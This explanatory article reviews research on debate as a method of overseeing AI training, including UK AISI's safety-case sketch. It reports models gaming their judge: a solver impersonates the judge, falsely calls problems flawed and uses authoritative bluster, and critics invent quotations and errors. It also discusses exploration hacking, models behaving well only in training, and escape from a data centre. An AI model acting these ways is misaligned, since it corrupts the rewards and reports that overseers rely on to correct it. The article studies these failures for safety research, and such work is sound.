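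The model trained with the judge alone learned tricks that had little to do with mathematics. It used authoritative language, declared that problems were flawed, and inserted comments in the voice of the judge or a critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions after 30% of the training, and in nearly all after 60%. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

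With a critic in the debate, the model still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but the other tricks did not become common. The critic found genuine gaps in solutions. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, but these objections rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

The comparison has some weaknesses. It compares three baseline runs with four debate runs that used different word limits or instructions, and only one run used the known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took more training to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the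 model, to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of the training went into writing solutions.

The result also depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without such measures, models trained by debate would probably learn to hack the judge by default. The limit has a drawback, though, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

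### What changed with a weaker judge or dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from the solver gave no advantage with the normal judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge was still nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without one.

The verdicts improved even though the debaters behaved badly. When arguing to the weak judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, and the solver's original solutions improved.

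In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes revealing that it was supposed to be wrong, but training taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. This is a mild test, because an instruction to be wrong is easier to unlearn than a dishonest aim a model has acquired in training. A critic instructed to mislead the weak judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge continued to believe it.

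Two attempts to make the judge's task easier without adding an opponent failed. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the model had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then declined quickly. In the theory of debate, small steps help the judge, but an opponent chooses which step to examine.

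The critic also seems better at assessing solutions than at convincing the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded it for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

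The task may have made debate look less useful than it could be, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a false step, the answer might still be correct, and the judge would have to solve the problem to find out. In the protocols with proofs, one false step is enough to decide the debate.

### Whether the critic has to learn too

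Training only the solver would take less compute than training both it and the critic. Arcadia Alignment found that this worked about as well in a simulation of training. The researchers had a model write many solutions and chose the ones that did best before the judge, without changing the model's weights. For a single question, choosing the best of ten solutions imitates the pressure that training would apply. Critiques can be selected the same way, by choosing those that count most against the solution.

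On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered the accuracy of the solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles, but it reduced accuracy on computer-checked proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, the debates outperformed giving the solver the same amount of extra text to think with, so their advantage did not come only from the added text.

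However, selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that solver and critic have to learn together, after early experiments in which training against a fixed critic did no better than training with the judge alone. The two results may be compatible. Choosing among ten solutions to one problem cannot produce a trick that works on every problem, but a long training run can, and a fixed critic will never learn to expose it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit of its method and suggests that training the critic may start to help only once the solver has learned to exploit an untrained one.

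Training has to discourage a critic from inventing errors. For its mathematics model DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did this by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. The second critic partly serves the same purpose as a rebuttal, but a solver writes a rebuttal to win, whereas the second critic only has to say whether the objections hold.

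### Which mistakes do the most harm

A judge that labels answers for training can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer does more damage, because it teaches the model that faulty reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward the model deserved.

By this measure, debate did well in their experiments, which used untrained debaters. In the three debater-judge pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only the solver, and rejected correct solutions about as often. Training the critic can upset this balance, since critics in both training studies learned to attack correct solutions. Some wrongful rejections are tolerable, but the solver has nothing to learn from if the critic wins nearly every debate.

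Elasky and colleagues suggest two checks before relying on debate for rewards. The critic should be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge should test the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken.

These checks are a hypothesis drawn from five pairs of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems and describes the condition differently, as a minimum ability the judge must have. Both versions imply that a developer cannot assume debate will help every weak judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI judges. They warn against fully automated training for high-stakes uses, though training takes far more verdicts than people could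 give.

### The premises of a safety case

None of these studies shows that a model trained by debate would be safe to use. In 2025, UK AISI set out what else a developer would have to show, in the form of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The argument concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, on a task that would take a person one or two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the model answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. The argument has to show that the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases, and that this level of accuracy is good enough. It rests on five premises.

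The judge cannot check the model's answers directly, so UK AISI compares them with the answers an ideal procedure would give. That procedure writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Nobody could carry this out, so a sound protocol has to give nearly the same answers with a feasible amount of work, and small deviations must not change the result.

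If obfuscated arguments can win, the protocol rewards false answers that the full procedure would expose. UK AISI planned to avoid this with prover-estimator debate, whose main theorem later needed correction. UK AISI also notes that a debater in this protocol can still change the meaning of a term between sub-claims, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination is meant to catch this, but nobody has yet combined it with prover-estimator debate. If only the stability condition fails, the developer loses useful answers but does not reward false ones.

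The premise of **good human input** requires that people's answers to the final questions contain no large systematic errors. The same requirement applies to the model that imitates those people, which is needed because training takes more verdicts than people can give. If people share a misconception, the ideal procedure gives wrong answers, and a perfect protocol will reproduce them. The imitating model might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment to help the model in training. UK AISI expects this premise to be among the hardest to establish. Developers can test judges on mathematics, where the right answers are known, but the results may not carry over to questions where they aren't.

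The protocol's guarantee concerns the best possible play, so training has to explore enough to get close to it. Training may get stuck at a worse strategy, but UK AISI worries more about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, both debaters might leave out a type of counterargument that would expose their own false answers, and training would seem to the developer to have finished. Kenton and colleagues measured stable results between neighbouring stages of training, but these cannot rule out exploration hacking, because debaters that hold back in the same way at every stage would produce them too.

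UK AISI admits that nobody yet knows how to provide strong evidence on this point. One idea is to hold the first debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it probably did not depend on the opponent failing to use available arguments. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model and measure the reward they reach, which gives a minimum that the trained model should match.

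This premise also depends on the previous one, because more exploration helps only if the reward is right. If the judge makes exploitable errors, a model that explores thoroughly will find them sooner.

A model may behave differently after training, because it meets new kinds of task or because it behaved well only while being trained. UK AISI therefore wants debates about the model's answers and actions to continue during use, with regular retraining on the verdicts. Without this, an error rate measured in training is weak evidence of the later error rate.

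Continued training also keeps putting pressure on the judge. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the baseline model got worse because training continued. Debate held up much better, but it was tested only for the length of an experiment and on one kind of problem. A system in use for months would need to stay stable for far longer.

Training by debate is suitable only where single errors are tolerable, because retraining corrects a model only after it has made mistakes. The harm from one wrong decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with what is at stake. If a bad answer wastes at most one day of a researcher's time and the model is retrained after every 100 answers, at most 100 days are lost between retrainings. But if one answer could let the system escape from the data centre, even retraining after every answer would be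 too late.

UK AISI argues that sabotaging research would take several bad actions, which a low error rate makes unlikely. The probability depends on how the errors are distributed across tasks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per task, gets one in 1,000 wrong on average, and needs ten wrong actions to ruin the result. If the errors are independent, it ruins about one task in nine million. If it instead makes ten errors in one task out of ten and none in the others, its average error rate is the same, but it ruins a tenth of its tasks.

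UK AISI recognises that the remaining errors might be deliberate and assumes the worst about each one. Resetting the data centre is supposed to keep the agent from spreading a plan over several tasks, though copies of the same model might coordinate without exchanging messages. As a further check, a version of the model trained to assess papers debates each paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate, like enlarging a jury, does not help if the paper exploits an error the judge always makes.

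UK AISI concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and it is not confident that the gaps can be closed. It still considers the exercise useful for turning a vague worry about scheming into narrower questions, such as whether a model is giving up reward it could have earned.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on how hard the problem is

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving disagreed about whether those gaps can be closed in time when they discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. Irving, who co-wrote both the original debate proposal and the safety-case sketch, is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new organisation. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people,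 is probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

The safety-case sketch gives some support to Yudkowsky's pessimism. UK AISI assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman, partly to set aside the possibility that the model manipulates its own training. It also says that the most dangerous systems will probably not meet the condition that single errors are tolerable. For those systems, continued training no longer provides protection, and the developer needs separate evidence that the model will behave in use as it did in training. If institutions cannot produce that evidence, better debate protocols will not make up for the lack of it.

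In support of Irving's side, debate may not have to work on such systems at first. An early system under careful restrictions could do alignment research, which could help make later systems safe. To justify using that early system, a developer could draw on tests of its behaviour or studies of its internal workings as well as debate. UK AISI considers gradual progress on each premise both possible and valuable. Irving has also said he hopes to see more debate experiments with human participants.

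This plan depends on people being able to judge the early system's research. Researchers can find and correct a flawed proof about a debate protocol, as they did in 2026, but much of alignment research has no clear test of correctness. The first important use of debate might therefore be in a field where its judges are least reliable.
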